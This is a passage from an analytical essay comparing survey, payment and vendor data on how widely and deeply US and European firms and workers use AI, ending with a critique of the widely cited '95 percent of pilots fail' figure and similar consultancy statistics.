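A factory with robot welders and no chatbots counts as an AI user in the SBU. Counting only firms that use LLMs to generate text lowers the SBU's employment-weighted rate from 78 to 54 percent. The rate for generative AI may be a little higher, because some of the excluded firms may use image generators.

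The SBU's broad list of AI technologies accounts for up to 24 of its 78 percentage points. Firms were using industrial robots and machine-learning models long before ChatGPT, so 54 percent is the better measure of how quickly businesses take up new AI.

The BTOS reports a lower rate than the RPS, even though it covers all AI and the RPS covers only generative AI. If the BTOS covered only generative AI, the gap would be wider.

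### How the surveys put the question

The lists in the SBU and the European survey may remind executives of systems they would not otherwise have thought of as AI, whereas the BTOS has only its general question.

A worker who has a chatbot tidy up a report is clearly using generative AI for their job, which is enough to answer yes to the RPS. Someone answering the BTOS for a firm with 300 staff has to decide whether a few colleagues doing this means that the business uses AI in one of its functions. The BTOS gives little guidance on this, and reasonable people will answer differently.

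The periods that the questions cover explain only a small part of the gap between the BTOS and the RPS. The BTOS question covers the previous two weeks, while the RPS question has no time limit and could count people who used AI once in the spring. But 35 percent of workers in the RPS had used generative AI at work in the previous week, so a two-week limit would have lowered the 41 percent by at most five or six points.

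### Who answers

The Census figure is 32 percent when weighted by employment, and the SBU figure is 54 percent when only LLMs are counted. The remaining 22-point gap understates the unexplained difference, because the Census figure still includes every kind of AI.

Gallup's polls of employees help to show how much estimates of AI use depend on who answers. Gallup asks employees whether their organisation has integrated AI. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp 2026) reports that 41 percent said it had in February 2026, three points more than in the previous quarter, so the figure for late 2025 was about 38 percent. Like the SBU and the employment-weighted BTOS, this is an estimate of the share of workers whose employer uses AI. For roughly the same months, that share is 78 percent based on executives' answers, 38 percent based on employees' answers, and 32 percent based on answers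 from the Census Bureau's business contacts.

The results differ partly because of the surveys' wording. Gallup asks about AI that an organisation has integrated to improve how it works, which is a stricter test than using one of seven technologies somewhere. Some of the difference probably also comes from how much respondents know about their organisation's use of AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) argues that executives are best placed to describe a firm's use of AI. Its survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia found that 69 percent of firms used it.

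Many employees do not know whether their employer uses AI. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that 47 percent of employees said their organisation had integrated AI and one in five were unsure, the same share as in earlier quarters. Even if everyone who was unsure in late 2025 worked for an organisation that had integrated AI, the share of employees at such organisations would have been about 58 percent. That is close to the SBU's 54 percent for LLMs but 20 points below its 78 percent for all AI, which suggests that executives were counting systems most of their staff never see or do not think of as AI.

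The BTOS has a similar problem. Respondents who answer "do not know" tend to work at larger firms, so their answers lower an employment-weighted rate more than a firm-weighted one.

### Use that employers have not approved

Employees who use AI without telling their employer raise the results of worker surveys but not those of firm surveys. In late 2025, 46 percent of employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, while 38 percent said their organisation had integrated it. Gallup suggested, when discussing an earlier gap in its figures, that some employees were using personal AI tools or did not know about their organisation's AI strategy (quoted in HR Dive).

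The Census data also support this. While 41 percent of workers used generative AI at work, only 32 percent worked for an employer that reported using AI, so some of the workers using it did not have an employer that reported doing so. Some of them probably work for the government or for themselves, and the BTOS covers neither group. Others work at firms whose contact person answered "do not know". The rest presumably use AI at firms that do not consider themselves AI users.

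Allen notes that surveys in 2023 and 2024 found a fair amount of AI use that managers or IT departments had not approved or did not know about. He doubts that this still explains much of the disagreement, because executives now report such high adoption. That is a good argument about the SBU, since little use can remain hidden when executives already report it, but a weaker one about the BTOS, where most firms still say they do not use AI.

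### The wish to look modern

People also shade their answers to make a good impression, and Allen thinks this bias has probably reversed direction. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, companies worried about leaking confidential data, so staff and managers had reason to keep quiet about using it. More recently, senior leaders have come under pressure to show that they are using AI to make their firms more efficient. This would inflate the SBU's figure more than the other two, because the SBU surveys those leaders.

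Nobody has measured how large the effect is. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected more from AI than employees did, which fits the idea that leaders exaggerate. But nine in ten of them said that AI had not yet affected productivity or employment at their firms, and an executive who mainly wanted to look modern would be unlikely to say that. Exaggeration probably raises the 78 percent figure somewhat, but it is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

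### Ramp's spending data

Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and software for paying bills, measures AI adoption with payment records rather than a survey. Its AI index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a firm as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product or service. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the index reached 56.8 percent in October 2026.

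Payments do not depend on anyone's memory or on what a manager thinks "AI" means. But the index misses free tools and employees' personal accounts, and it counts subscriptions that nobody uses. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that the index also misses AI built into other software.

The bigger problem is that Ramp's customers are more "tech-forward" than typical businesses, as Ramp's *Business Spending Report* (2026) acknowledges. The report shows a rate of 50.4 percent for March 2026 next to the Census Bureau's 18.9 percent. Yet it also says that more than half of US businesses now pay for AI, and the St. Louis Fed wrote of "more than half of all businesses", though both statements are true only of Ramp's customers.

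Firm size does not explain the difference. In September 2026, half of Ramp's customers with fewer than 25 employees paid for AI. In the BTOS, only 21 to 23 percent of firms with fewer than 20 employees used AI, paid or free. Small firms that run their finances through Ramp evidently differ from the average small firm.

Ramp argues that actual adoption is probably even higher than its index shows, because the index misses free tools. That is a fair point about Ramp's own customers, but it does not follow for American firms in general, because the unusual sample pushes that estimate up. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, which launched a new version of the index in June 2026, says the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%", though the index has yet to reach 60%. The new version also changed how Ramp tracks vendors, so comparisons across that date need some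 care.

### Gallup's worker polls

Gallup's headline figure is the natural comparison for the RPS because both count workers. In August 2026, 53 percent of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. Gallup's samples are large. A year earlier, it surveyed 23,068 employed adults online, according to Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*.

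Gallup's figures have been consistently higher than the RPS's, by about five points in late 2025 and seven in the second quarter of 2026. Gallup asks about all AI and counts people who use it only a few times a year, while the RPS asks only about generative AI. Given these differences, the two series agree rather well. The surveys are independent, and both found that around half of workers used AI in 2026, so the RPS result is unlikely to be a fluke.

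### Britain and the European Union

Like the BTOS, the UK Office for National Statistics' Business Insights and Conditions Survey asks firms about AI. Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) chart its results up to 2025 in *More than Just Plug & Play*. At the end of the chart, 24.3 percent of firms with fewer than ten employees used AI. The rate rose with each size category, reaching 44.4 percent among firms with 250 or more employees. Most firms are small, so a firm-weighted British rate would have to be near the bottom of that range, and an employment-weighted rate would be well above the firm-weighted one. The American and British surveys thus show the same pattern, although the British rates were higher than the BTOS rates at the end of 2025, possibly because the questions differed.

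Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, also surveys enterprises, so its results are better compared with the BTOS than with the RPS or Gallup. But Eurostat asks about a list of technologies, which probably raises the adoption rates it reports, so a higher Eurostat figure is not good evidence that European firms are ahead.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) covers European workers, using face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 people in 35 countries. In 2024, 12 percent used generative AI in their jobs, with national rates ranging from under 3 percent to about a quarter. The 12 percent isn't comparable with recent American figures, because most of the interviews took place in the first half of 2024, before the RPS included any questions about AI. Henseke also cites an estimate that three in ten European workers may have used AI-powered tools by 2025.

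### Choosing a measure

Benaich (2026), an investor, compares several such measures in *AI adoption in 2026* and recommends choosing between them by purpose, using surveys to estimate how many businesses AI has reached and payment data to measure paid demand. For the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky, it is most useful to know whether AI has entered production, meaning routine use in real work. The table shows how far each measure can help answer that question.

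| Measure | What it counts | Latest figure | Bearing on production work |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTOS | Firms using AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% (October 2026) | Closest answer for firms |
| BTOS, weighted by employment | Workers whose firm used AI in the past two weeks | At least about 34% (October 2026) | Closest answer for the economy |
| RPS | Workers using generative AI in their jobs | 45.2% (May 2026) | Closest answer for workers |
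| SBU | Workers whose firm uses any of seven technologies | 78%, or 54% for LLMs (November 2025) | Upper bound on access |
| Gallup | Workers using AI at least a few times a year | 53% (August 2026) | Upper bound on regular use |
| Ramp | Ramp customers paying for AI in a given month | 56.8% (October 2026) | Demand among unusually technical firms |

The BTOS comes closest to measuring deployment by firms because it asks about the business itself and counts only recent use. However, a firm still running a trial can count the same as one that relies on AI.

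A better question would separate testing AI from using it, as the UK's Management and Expectations Survey for 2023 did. The survey covered firms with at least ten employees. Coyle and colleagues found that 8.6 percent of respondents used AI in their processes or methods, and another 9.2 percent had tested it but did not use it. Counting testing as adoption would have roughly doubled the reported rate.

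The RPS provides the best evidence on workers because it counts AI use on the job whether or not the employer knows about it. It cannot show that a firm has reorganised anything around AI, since an office where everyone privately polishes emails with a chatbot would score 100 percent.

The SBU, Gallup and Ramp figures cannot establish that AI has entered production work. The SBU's 78 percent is an upper bound on the share of people using AI that their employer provides, and its 54 percent is the equivalent bound for LLMs. Gallup's 53 percent is an upper bound on the share who use AI regularly. Ramp's figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the national rate, because its customers are unusually keen on technology and its records leave out free tools. The same caution applies to a McKinsey survey that Benaich includes, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation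 regularly used AI in at least one function. The 1,719 respondents came from 97 countries, and more than a third worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

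## How much of a firm's work the AI actually does

How much of a firm's work AI does matters more for the two forecasts than the adoption rate. AI can transform output only if it does a substantial share of the work, but a firm can count as an adopter even if AI does almost none of it.

A firm's use of AI can be divided into four levels of depth. At the first, someone has used AI at least once. At the second, people use it regularly, at least a few times a week. At the third, the firm changes a workflow, rearranging who does what to suit the tool. At the fourth, the firm delegates to AI tasks that an employee used to do. Surveys cover the first two levels fairly well, but most of the evidence on the last two comes from the BTOS supplement of winter 2025–26.

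### Functions and tasks

In their 2026 study of the supplement, Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions listed. Sales and marketing was the most common use, at 52 percent of these firms, followed by strategy and business development at 45 percent and IT at 41 percent. Firms were least likely to use AI in distribution, production and sourcing, the functions closest to making and moving goods.

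The 57 percent figure probably makes AI use look narrower than it is, because most US firms are tiny. A plumber with two assistants has no human resources department in which to use AI, and three functions could be most of the business's office work. The same count would be much stronger evidence of narrow use at a company with 5,000 staff.

The supplement also covered what workers did with generative AI. In 85 percent of the firms where workers used it, they used it to write or edit text. Half of these firms mentioned searching for information or technical help, and 47 percent mentioned analysing documents. About two thirds limited its use to three tasks or fewer. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that only 13 percent mentioned coding. Most businesses, unlike law firms, don't sell written work, so help with writing speeds up their correspondence rather than the making of their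 product.

### What firms changed

Tabarrok reports that 64 percent of firms using AI told the Bureau they had changed nothing about the business to use it. About 15 percent had built new workflows, 15 percent had trained existing staff, and just over 1 percent had hired anyone with AI skills. Since 18 percent of firms used AI that winter, roughly 3 percent of all firms had built a new workflow for it.

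The 64 percent is ambiguous evidence of friction because the question on changes cannot separate two possible groups of firms. Some may have got little from AI because they left everything else as it was. Others may have found that a chatbot fitted their existing work well enough, in which case deployment was easy.

*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) describes an example of a larger change. The consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant from the software company SAP and connected it to KPMG's records of moving clients from one software system to another, which included 200,000 pages of internal documentation. KPMG trained no model, and its competitors can buy the same assistant. The hard part was deciding which of three million documents were worth giving the assistant. Coding errors reportedly fell by half, and consultants said they saved around 90 minutes a day.

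Castellacci argues that researchers should count individual applications of AI instead of firms. A company might have both a chatbot that hardly anyone opens and a system like KPMG's, and a yes-or-no question about whether the company uses AI cannot distinguish between them. But a case study cannot show how common systems like KPMG's are, and successful projects are more likely to be written up than stalled pilots.

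### Helping employees or taking over their tasks

Firms mostly use AI to help employees with work they already do. Bonney and colleagues report that 66 percent of firms used it only in this way, and 91 percent at least partly so. Tabarrok gives much lower figures from the same supplement. Among firms using AI, 44 percent said it had supplemented or enhanced an employee's work, 10 percent said it had performed a task an employee used to do, and 11 percent said it had introduced a task nobody had been doing.

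The two sets of figures are consistent if the higher ones exclude firms that reported no effect on tasks. If so, the 44 percent of all adopters and the 91 percent of those reporting an effect are the same firms, which means about 48 percent of adopters reported an effect. The rest presumably noticed no change in anyone's tasks or could not say. That would be a more striking sign of shallow use than the narrow range of functions.

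Among firms where AI had taken over some of employees' tasks, 71 percent said it had taken over only a small number. The share reporting a "moderate number" had risen from 13 to 22 percent since the first supplement two years earlier, and the share reporting a "large number" had risen from 2.4 to 7.1 percent. If 10 percent of adopters had handed over any tasks, and 29 percent of those had handed over more than a small number, that is about 3 percent of adopters, or one US firm in 200.

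### Hours of use and time saved

Worker surveys give a better idea of how much of the working week involves AI. Gallup found that in August 2026, 16 percent of US employees used AI daily and 32 percent used it at least a few times a week. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) reports that in the RPS in late 2024, 10 percent of workers used generative AI every workday and another 17 percent used it on some workdays. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that nearly 90 percent of AI users use it every week but only a quarter use it every day, counting both personal and work use.

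The RPS also estimates hours of use. Workers who used generative AI in the previous week report whether they used it on one, several or all of their workdays, and choose a range for the time they spent using it on those days. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) explains the survey's calculation, which takes the midpoint between the lowest and highest number of hours that fit the answers. Someone who used AI for "1 to 4 hours" on each of five days could have used it for 5 to 20 hours, so the survey records 12.5. The estimates are rough for any one person and somewhat better for averages.

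*Does generative AI save time at work?* (The FRED Blog) reports that, by this method, generative AI assisted 6.3 percent of all US work hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4.1 percent about a year and a half earlier. To measure time saved, the survey asks users how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. Non-users count as saving nothing. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) estimates from the answers that AI saved 2.2 percent of all work hours, up from 1.4 percent in late 2024. Workers reported saving about one hour for every three they spent using AI.

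The FRED Blog concludes that existing users are "leaning on it more heavily". But the averages include everyone who works, so they rise when more people start using AI, even if each user does exactly as much with it as before. Dividing by the share of workers who used AI in the previous week separates the two:

Late 2024: 1.41 ÷ 27 ≈ 5.2 percent of each user's hours saved

Second quarter of 2026: 2.17 ÷ 39.2 ≈ 5.5 percent of each user's hours saved

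In a 40-hour week, both come to a little over two hours. The same division for hours of use gives about six hours a week at both dates. This is approximate, because users may work longer or shorter weeks than other people. But *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) also found that average weekly hours of use among people who use AI for work had stayed flat since November 2024. Nearly all the growth came from new users. Executives in the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI even less, an average of 1.5 hours a week.

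Average AI use can stay flat even as earlier users do more with it, if newcomers start with an email or two a week and pull the average down.

Hours of use may also be becoming a less useful measure. A worker who spends ten minutes instructing an AI agent and then leaves it running for three hours is counted as using AI for ten minutes. The question about time saved should capture the agent's work, but its highest answer is "more than 4" hours a week, so a programmer who saved 20 hours gives the same answer as one who saved five. If a small group of workers is delegating a great deal to AI, the RPS will understate how much.

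### Few workers in each occupation

From August 2025 to May 2026, the RPS also collected data on occupations and tasks from nearly 14,000 workers. A list of every task in the economy would be too long, so Bick and colleagues first asked for each worker's occupation, then used O*NET, a US government-sponsored database of occupations, to pick its ten most important tasks. Workers ticked the ones they did regularly, 4.7 on average, and users of generative AI then ticked which of those tasks AI helped them with. The adoption rate for a task is the share of workers doing it who use AI for it.

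Bick and colleagues call AI adoption "widespread but shallow". In over 80 percent of occupations, more than a fifth of workers used AI, so it has spread far beyond technology jobs. But only about 40 percent of occupations had more than half of their workers using it. Adoption rates for individual tasks were much lower, with fewer than 3 percent of tasks above 50 percent and none above 70 percent.

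"Shallow" here means that many people in the same line of work don't use AI. This is separate from the findings that users spend few hours with AI and that firms haven't changed their workflows, though all three limit how much work AI does.

Generative AI use was highest for reading documents to gather technical information, at 61.3 percent, and preparing research reports, at 60.7 percent. No respondent reported using it to drive a truck or collect biological specimens from patients. Even in occupations with very high adoption, such as public relations, where about 80 percent of specialists used it, workers often used it for different parts of the job.

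A simple model from the same paper shows how these rates limit the effect on the economy:

percentage gain in output = sum over all tasks of (task's share of work × adoption rate × productivity gain for adopters)

Suppose preparing research reports made up 2 percent of all work, 60 percent of the people who prepare them used AI, and AI made those people 50 percent more productive at this task. Total output would rise by 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.6 percent. Even if everyone who prepares the reports used AI, the gain would be only 1 percent. Large effects on output therefore require high adoption across many tasks, or very large gains in the tasks where people already use AI. The model is deliberately simple and leaves out what workers do with the time they save.

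How much AI could do in an occupation only partly predicts how many of its workers use it. Researchers have built several "exposure scores", which rate occupations by how far AI could affect them. Bick and colleagues found that these scores explained between 5 and 53 percent of the variation in actual use across occupations, depending on the score. According to a St. Louis Fed column on the study (2026), 16.8 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants used AI, compared with a predicted 61 percent. The column mentions sensitive records as a likely reason, which would make the low use a case of deployment friction. By contrast, 70.9 percent of special education teachers used AI, roughly double the prediction.

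Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, while age, education and sex explained little of the difference between workers. Bick and colleagues suggest that people make a one-time effort to learn the tool on a task where the benefit is obvious, then try it on others. If they are right, today's newcomers should use AI for more of their tasks as they gain practice, even if the models don't improve. But the keenest users may also have started earliest, in which case experience has less effect than the comparison suggests.

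The survey misses some AI use because it asks about only ten tasks per occupation, and respondents may not think of automatic writing suggestions as generative AI. But it counts someone who uses AI for one research report in five as an adopter of the whole task, so a 60 percent adoption rate does not mean that AI does 60 percent of the task.

### Growth inside ChatGPT Enterprise customers

Records kept by AI companies show much faster growth than the RPS does. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) is a study of ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI sells to organisations. Three of the five authors work at OpenAI, and the other two, from Columbia Business School and the Wharton School, contributed as paid contractors.

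The study covered organisations that adopted the product between January 2024 and March 2026, and counted output tokens, the small chunks of text that the models generate. Total output grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output from customers that had adopted by June 2025 grew about fourfold, so they accounted for about half of the increase and new customers for the rest.

Existing customers' token use grew fourfold in nine months while hours in the RPS stayed flat. Both can be true because tokens and hours largely measure different things. More tokens can mean that more employees use the tool, that each employee asks for more, or that the model gives longer answers. Growth sped up in early 2026 for old and new customers at the same time, which Chatterji and colleagues take as a sign that something affected customers broadly, beyond the usual growth after adoption. A new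 model could have had that effect by being more useful or just by writing more. Most of the growth came from ordinary ChatGPT use, and a small part came from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The figures are also relative to June 2025, so they do not measure how much of these organisations' work AI does. If each employee at an insurer went from generating one page a week with AI to four, the insurer would match the growth rate even though very little of its work had changed.

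Chatterji and colleagues examined who used the product in a smaller group of 1,764 organisations with usable job titles, six months after each had adopted it. They also examined about 17.4 million messages. Use extended well beyond technical staff. At the average organisation, engineers and other technical practitioners made up about 11 percent of weekly users, and executives, founders and partners about 9 percent. Early-career workers and trainees sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user at the same organisation. These figures cover only users, so they don't show what share of an organisation's staff used the product.

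Software classified messages by task in 973 of the organisations. More than half of weekly users did some documentation or technical writing with ChatGPT, and nearly half did technical digital work. This resembles the Census finding that writing is the most common use. However, Bick and colleagues compared the RPS with earlier studies of chat records and found that the classifiers in those studies favoured generic tasks because they had no data on the user's occupation. A lawyer editing a contract is drafting a legal document, but the text alone may look like editing. In one such study, more than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents", a task found in the occupations of only 2.4 percent of workers.

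ChatGPT Enterprise customers are also unusual companies. Among US public companies, the median adopter had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-adopter. Larger companies were more likely to adopt the product but used it less per employee, which fits the distinction between buying access and using it heavily. For the gradualist forecast, the study is the best evidence that use can deepen quickly after a firm adopts AI, but the seller produced it, and it covers buyers who had good reason to expect a benefit.

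### Software development and restaurants

AI use is heaviest in software development. Bick and colleagues found that 78.8 percent of software developers used generative AI at work. Across computing and mathematical occupations, the rate rose from 54 percent in mid-2024 to 77.6 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026). Workers in these occupations used AI for 15.1 percent of their work hours and saved 4.8 percent of their hours by using it, both more than double the figures for all workers.

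The share of hours assisted was 9.7 percent two quarters earlier. Better coding agents could explain the jump, but some of it may be chance, because each wave of the survey includes only about 3,500 employed people, few of whom work in computing.

*An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (Giray, Demirörs and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. Eighty percent used generative AI regularly, many of them daily or almost daily, mostly to write code and then to test and check it. The respondents were not a random sample, but the rate is close to the RPS figure for American developers. Even in software, organisations had changed less than individual habits. Employers had often provided the tools, but fewer had invested in training, clear policies or defined objectives, and most teams had no objective measure of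 productivity.

Restaurants and hotels are near the other end of the range. In accommodation and food services, 30.5 percent of workers used generative AI at work in the second quarter of 2026, about twice the share in mid-2024. It saved 1.6 percent of work hours in the industry, and 1.2 percent in food preparation and serving occupations, which exclude the industry's office staff. Nobody in the task survey reported using AI to present menus to customers. Managers writing rotas, advertisements and emails probably account for much of the industry's use.

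The difference comes mostly from the share of workers who use AI. Dividing hours saved by that share gives savings of about 6 percent of a user's hours in computing and 5 percent in accommodation and food services. The real gap per user may be wider, because the survey recorded all the largest savings as "more than 4" hours, and these are probably more common among programmers.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both allowed for deep use of AI in programming, so seeing it there does little to settle their argument. They disagreed about whether the rest of the economy would follow. So far it has followed much more in how many people use AI than in how much work AI does.

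### The ladder with numbers

The table gives the available figures for each rung. The two upper figures for firms are shares of adopters multiplied by the 18 percent of firms that used AI in winter 2025–26. The workflow figure for workers is calculated the same way. In May 2026, about 47 percent of employees worked at organisations that had integrated AI, and 14 percent of those employees told Gallup they strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

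| Rung | Share of US workers | Share of US firms |
|---|---|---|
| Any use | 53% (August 2026) | 18% (winter 2025–26) |
| Regular use | 32% at least a few times a week, 16% daily (August 2026) | No figure |
| Changed workflow | About 7% say AI has transformed work at their organisation (May 2026) | About 3% built new workflows (winter 2025–26) |
| Delegated work | No figure | About 2% for any task, 0.5% for more than a few (winter 2025–26) |

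The share of workers and firms falls quickly at higher levels of AI use, but the group at one level is not always a subset of the group below it. A firm can let AI take over a task without building a new workflow, and Gallup's respondents were judging their whole organisation, not their own jobs. The 7 percent includes only people who answered "strongly agree", so it leaves out those who had seen smaller changes.

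The evidence is weakest for the highest level of use, where AI performs a task an employee used to do. A firm that reports this may mean that an agent handles the task unattended, or that a manager now gets a first draft from a chatbot instead of from an assistant. The figures also count each firm equally, so they give little weight to the large companies where AI could affect output most. They cover last winter, and although a quarter of firms used AI by October 2026, the Census Bureau has not published a newer count of how many had delegated work to it.

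## What reports of failed company pilots show

Companies usually test an AI system in a pilot, a limited trial with a few users, before using it for real work. Official surveys seldom track pilots, so most figures on their outcomes come from consultancies, market researchers and software vendors. The best-known figure is that 95 percent of pilots fail. If that were right, generative AI would have made almost no progress inside companies by 2025, regardless of what the surveys found about adoption.

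### Where the 95 percent came from

In July 2025, Challapally, Pease and colleagues estimated in *The GenAI Divide* that companies had invested $30–40 billion in generative AI, and wrote that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". Their group, Project NANDA, grew out of the MIT Media Lab, so the press usually credited the finding to MIT.

"The GenAI Divide: State of AI in Business 2025" draws on a review of more than 300 publicly disclosed company AI projects, interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, and a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. The research ran from January to June 2025, and the report labels its findings preliminary.

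The claim reached a wide audience in August through the Fortune article *MIT report* (Estrada, 2025), which said that 95 percent of company pilots were failing. Estrada gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 employees, but neither figure matches the original report. Estrada also described the successful 5 percent as pilots that achieved rapid revenue growth, a test that Challapally and colleagues did not apply.

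"The GenAI Divide" is not much more consistent in its own use of the 5 percent figure. In different places, it applies the figure to organisations that get any return, pilots that earn millions, custom tools that reach production, and large companies with AI built into their workflows at scale. A company could easily meet one of these descriptions but not the others.

The researchers also defined success in two ways. Beside the main chart, a custom tool succeeds if users or executives have reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable performance targets, and the researchers assessed the financial return six months after the pilot. If an accounts team reports that a tool saves it an hour a day, but nobody measures the saving, the tool passes the first test and fails the second. Failing either test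 does not mean that the company got nothing from the tool.

Six months is also a short time for a large company. Challapally and colleagues found that companies with over $100 million in annual revenue took nine months or longer to go from pilot to full implementation. A project on that schedule would still be unfinished when they measured its return. They acknowledge in the appendix that the six-month window may understate success for complex systems.

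### The arithmetic of pilots and production

The 95 percent most likely comes from a chart of how many organisations reached each stage with general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and with custom or task-specific tools, such as software that reviews contracts. The last column below shows successes divided by pilots.

| Type of AI | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented | Successes as a share of pilots |
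|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 80% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Custom or task-specific tools | 60% | 20% | 5% | 25% |

Of every 100 organisations, 60 looked into custom tools, 20 piloted one and 5 succeeded, which is a quarter of those that ran a pilot. Of the other 95, 40 never looked into custom tools, 40 looked but did not run a pilot, and only 15 ran a pilot that did not succeed.

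Chatbots did far better, with four successes for every five organisations that piloted them. The report gives about 83 percent, presumably from unrounded figures. The comparison may overstate chatbots' advantage, because Challapally and colleagues gave their demanding definition of success only for custom tools. Elsewhere they describe the 40 percent only as organisations that report deployment.

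The one-in-four figure is also uncertain. It is valid only if all three percentages refer to the same group of organisations, but the report cautions that sample sizes vary and that the figures are only "directionally accurate". If the group is the 52 organisations interviewed, about ten ran a custom pilot and two or three succeeded. With numbers that small, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 10 percent to over half. The chart also counts organisations rather than pilots, so a company that ran eight pilots and kept one would presumably appear as a success.

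Another result in the report is hard to reconcile with either figure. Challapally and colleagues write that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67 percent of the time, and tools built in-house about 33 percent, which would make the overall success rate at least 33 percent. However, a table elsewhere in the report labels nearly the same numbers "% of Deployments", and they add up to almost 100. They may therefore be each approach's share of the successful projects rather than success rates.

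### The critics and the authors' interest

*Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study*, written by Raynovich for the research firm Futuriom, collects the main objections to the report. It quotes Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor, who read the report several times without finding support for the 95 percent figure. Werbach noted that the nearest figure concerned only custom tools, and that by the report's definition "'unsuccessful' explicitly does not mean 'zero returns'". Werbach called on Project NANDA to release its full data or retract the report. Raynovich also objects to counting organisations without a pilot as failures.

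These objections are sound, but Raynovich's counter-evidence is weak. Futuriom keeps a database of more than 130 company case studies, all reporting benefits, and he argues that 95 percent of companies can't be failing if some of the largest are succeeding. But 130 successes are compatible with thousands of failures, and he concedes that the database favours successful projects. He also complains that the report never explains its scores for different industries, although it lists the five indicators behind them. The scores measure disruption to an industry, such as changes in market share, so a zero for energy does not mean that energy companies gained nothing from AI.

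Raynovich also questions the authors' motives. NANDA, short for Networked Agents and Decentralized Architecture, develops technical standards that let AI agents find and work with one another. Challapally and colleagues conclude that pilots stall because the tools don't remember or learn, and that agents with lasting memory "directly" address the problem. They name NANDA among the frameworks they say will decide which vendors succeed, and warn buyers that time to act is running out. The project's stake in agent software gave it a reason to find that existing tools were failing for lack of such software, though this does not make the interviews false.

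### Abandoned projects in S&P Global's survey

The financial data company S&P Global (2025) reported that 42 percent of the companies it surveyed had abandoned most of their AI initiatives before they reached production, up from 17 percent a year earlier. According to CIO Dive, the survey had more than 1,000 respondents in North America and Europe.

The 42 percent is the share of companies that dropped more than half of their projects. A company that dropped six of its ten projects counts the same as one that dropped all ten, and a company that dropped five does not count. Measured by project, the average organisation scrapped 46 percent of its proofs of concept (small tests of whether an idea works), so more than half had survived or were still under way.

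Even for the 46 percent figure, it is unclear how far projects got before companies scrapped them. One summary of the survey refers to projects scrapped before production, while another from S&P Global refers to projects scrapped between proof of concept and "broad adoption". The second could include a tool that one department used for months before dropping it.

Failures rose as use of AI grew. Among organisations investing in AI, the share with generative AI in production rose from 41 to 60 percent in a year, and the share using it across the organisation rose from 13 to 27 percent. S&P Global attributes the higher failure rate to this faster uptake. That is plausible, since many companies would be trying AI for the first time, but two years of data cannot establish the cause.

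### Gartner's forecasts

In July 2024 the technology research and advisory firm Gartner (2024) predicted that companies would abandon at least 30 percent of generative AI projects after the proof of concept by the end of 2025. Gartner's later *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* put the actual share at 50 percent or more.

The forecast was therefore right by Gartner's own count, but "at least 30 percent" would have been right for any result from 30 to 100 percent. The count is hard to assess because Gartner reports analyzing "hundreds" of implementations but doesn't say exactly how many, how it chose them or what it asked. It also lists the same four causes, in the same words, as in the forecast: poor data quality, inadequate risk controls, escalating costs and unclear business value. New data may have confirmed all four, but readers cannot check this.

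Another Gartner forecast, still open, is that companies will cancel more than 40 percent of projects using AI agents by the end of 2027. DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026) reports that Gartner analyst Hironori Hayashi discussed the prediction at a conference in Japan in August 2026.

Gartner's surveys also show how much the definition of success matters. In 2026 Gartner found, in a survey of 1,303 respondents, that 22 percent of organisations had successfully scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first" approach (Kitson, 2026, *International report shows only a quarter of companies are scaling AI successfully*). In October, *Gartner report finds just 3% of organizations say they've hit productivity* (Moore, 2026) gave the result for a much stricter measure: 3 percent said they had met their productivity and savings goals.

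Someone could therefore cite Gartner for a failure rate of 50, 78 or 97 percent. The 97 percent figure depends on how ambitious companies' goals were as well as on their results. A company that hoped to cut costs by 30 percent and cut them by 10 percent missed its goal but still saved money. About 11 percent of the organisations in the scaling survey could not calculate their return because they did not know what their function had spent on AI in 2025.

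### What Deloitte asked

For *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), the consulting firm Deloitte asked 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries to estimate what percentage of their AI experiments they had moved into production so far. A quarter answered 40 percent or more. In September 2026, The News International misreported this result in *Only 25% of enterprise AI pilots reach production, Deloitte finds*.

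The 25 percent is therefore a share of respondents, and says little about the share of pilots. The answers allow a wide range of averages:

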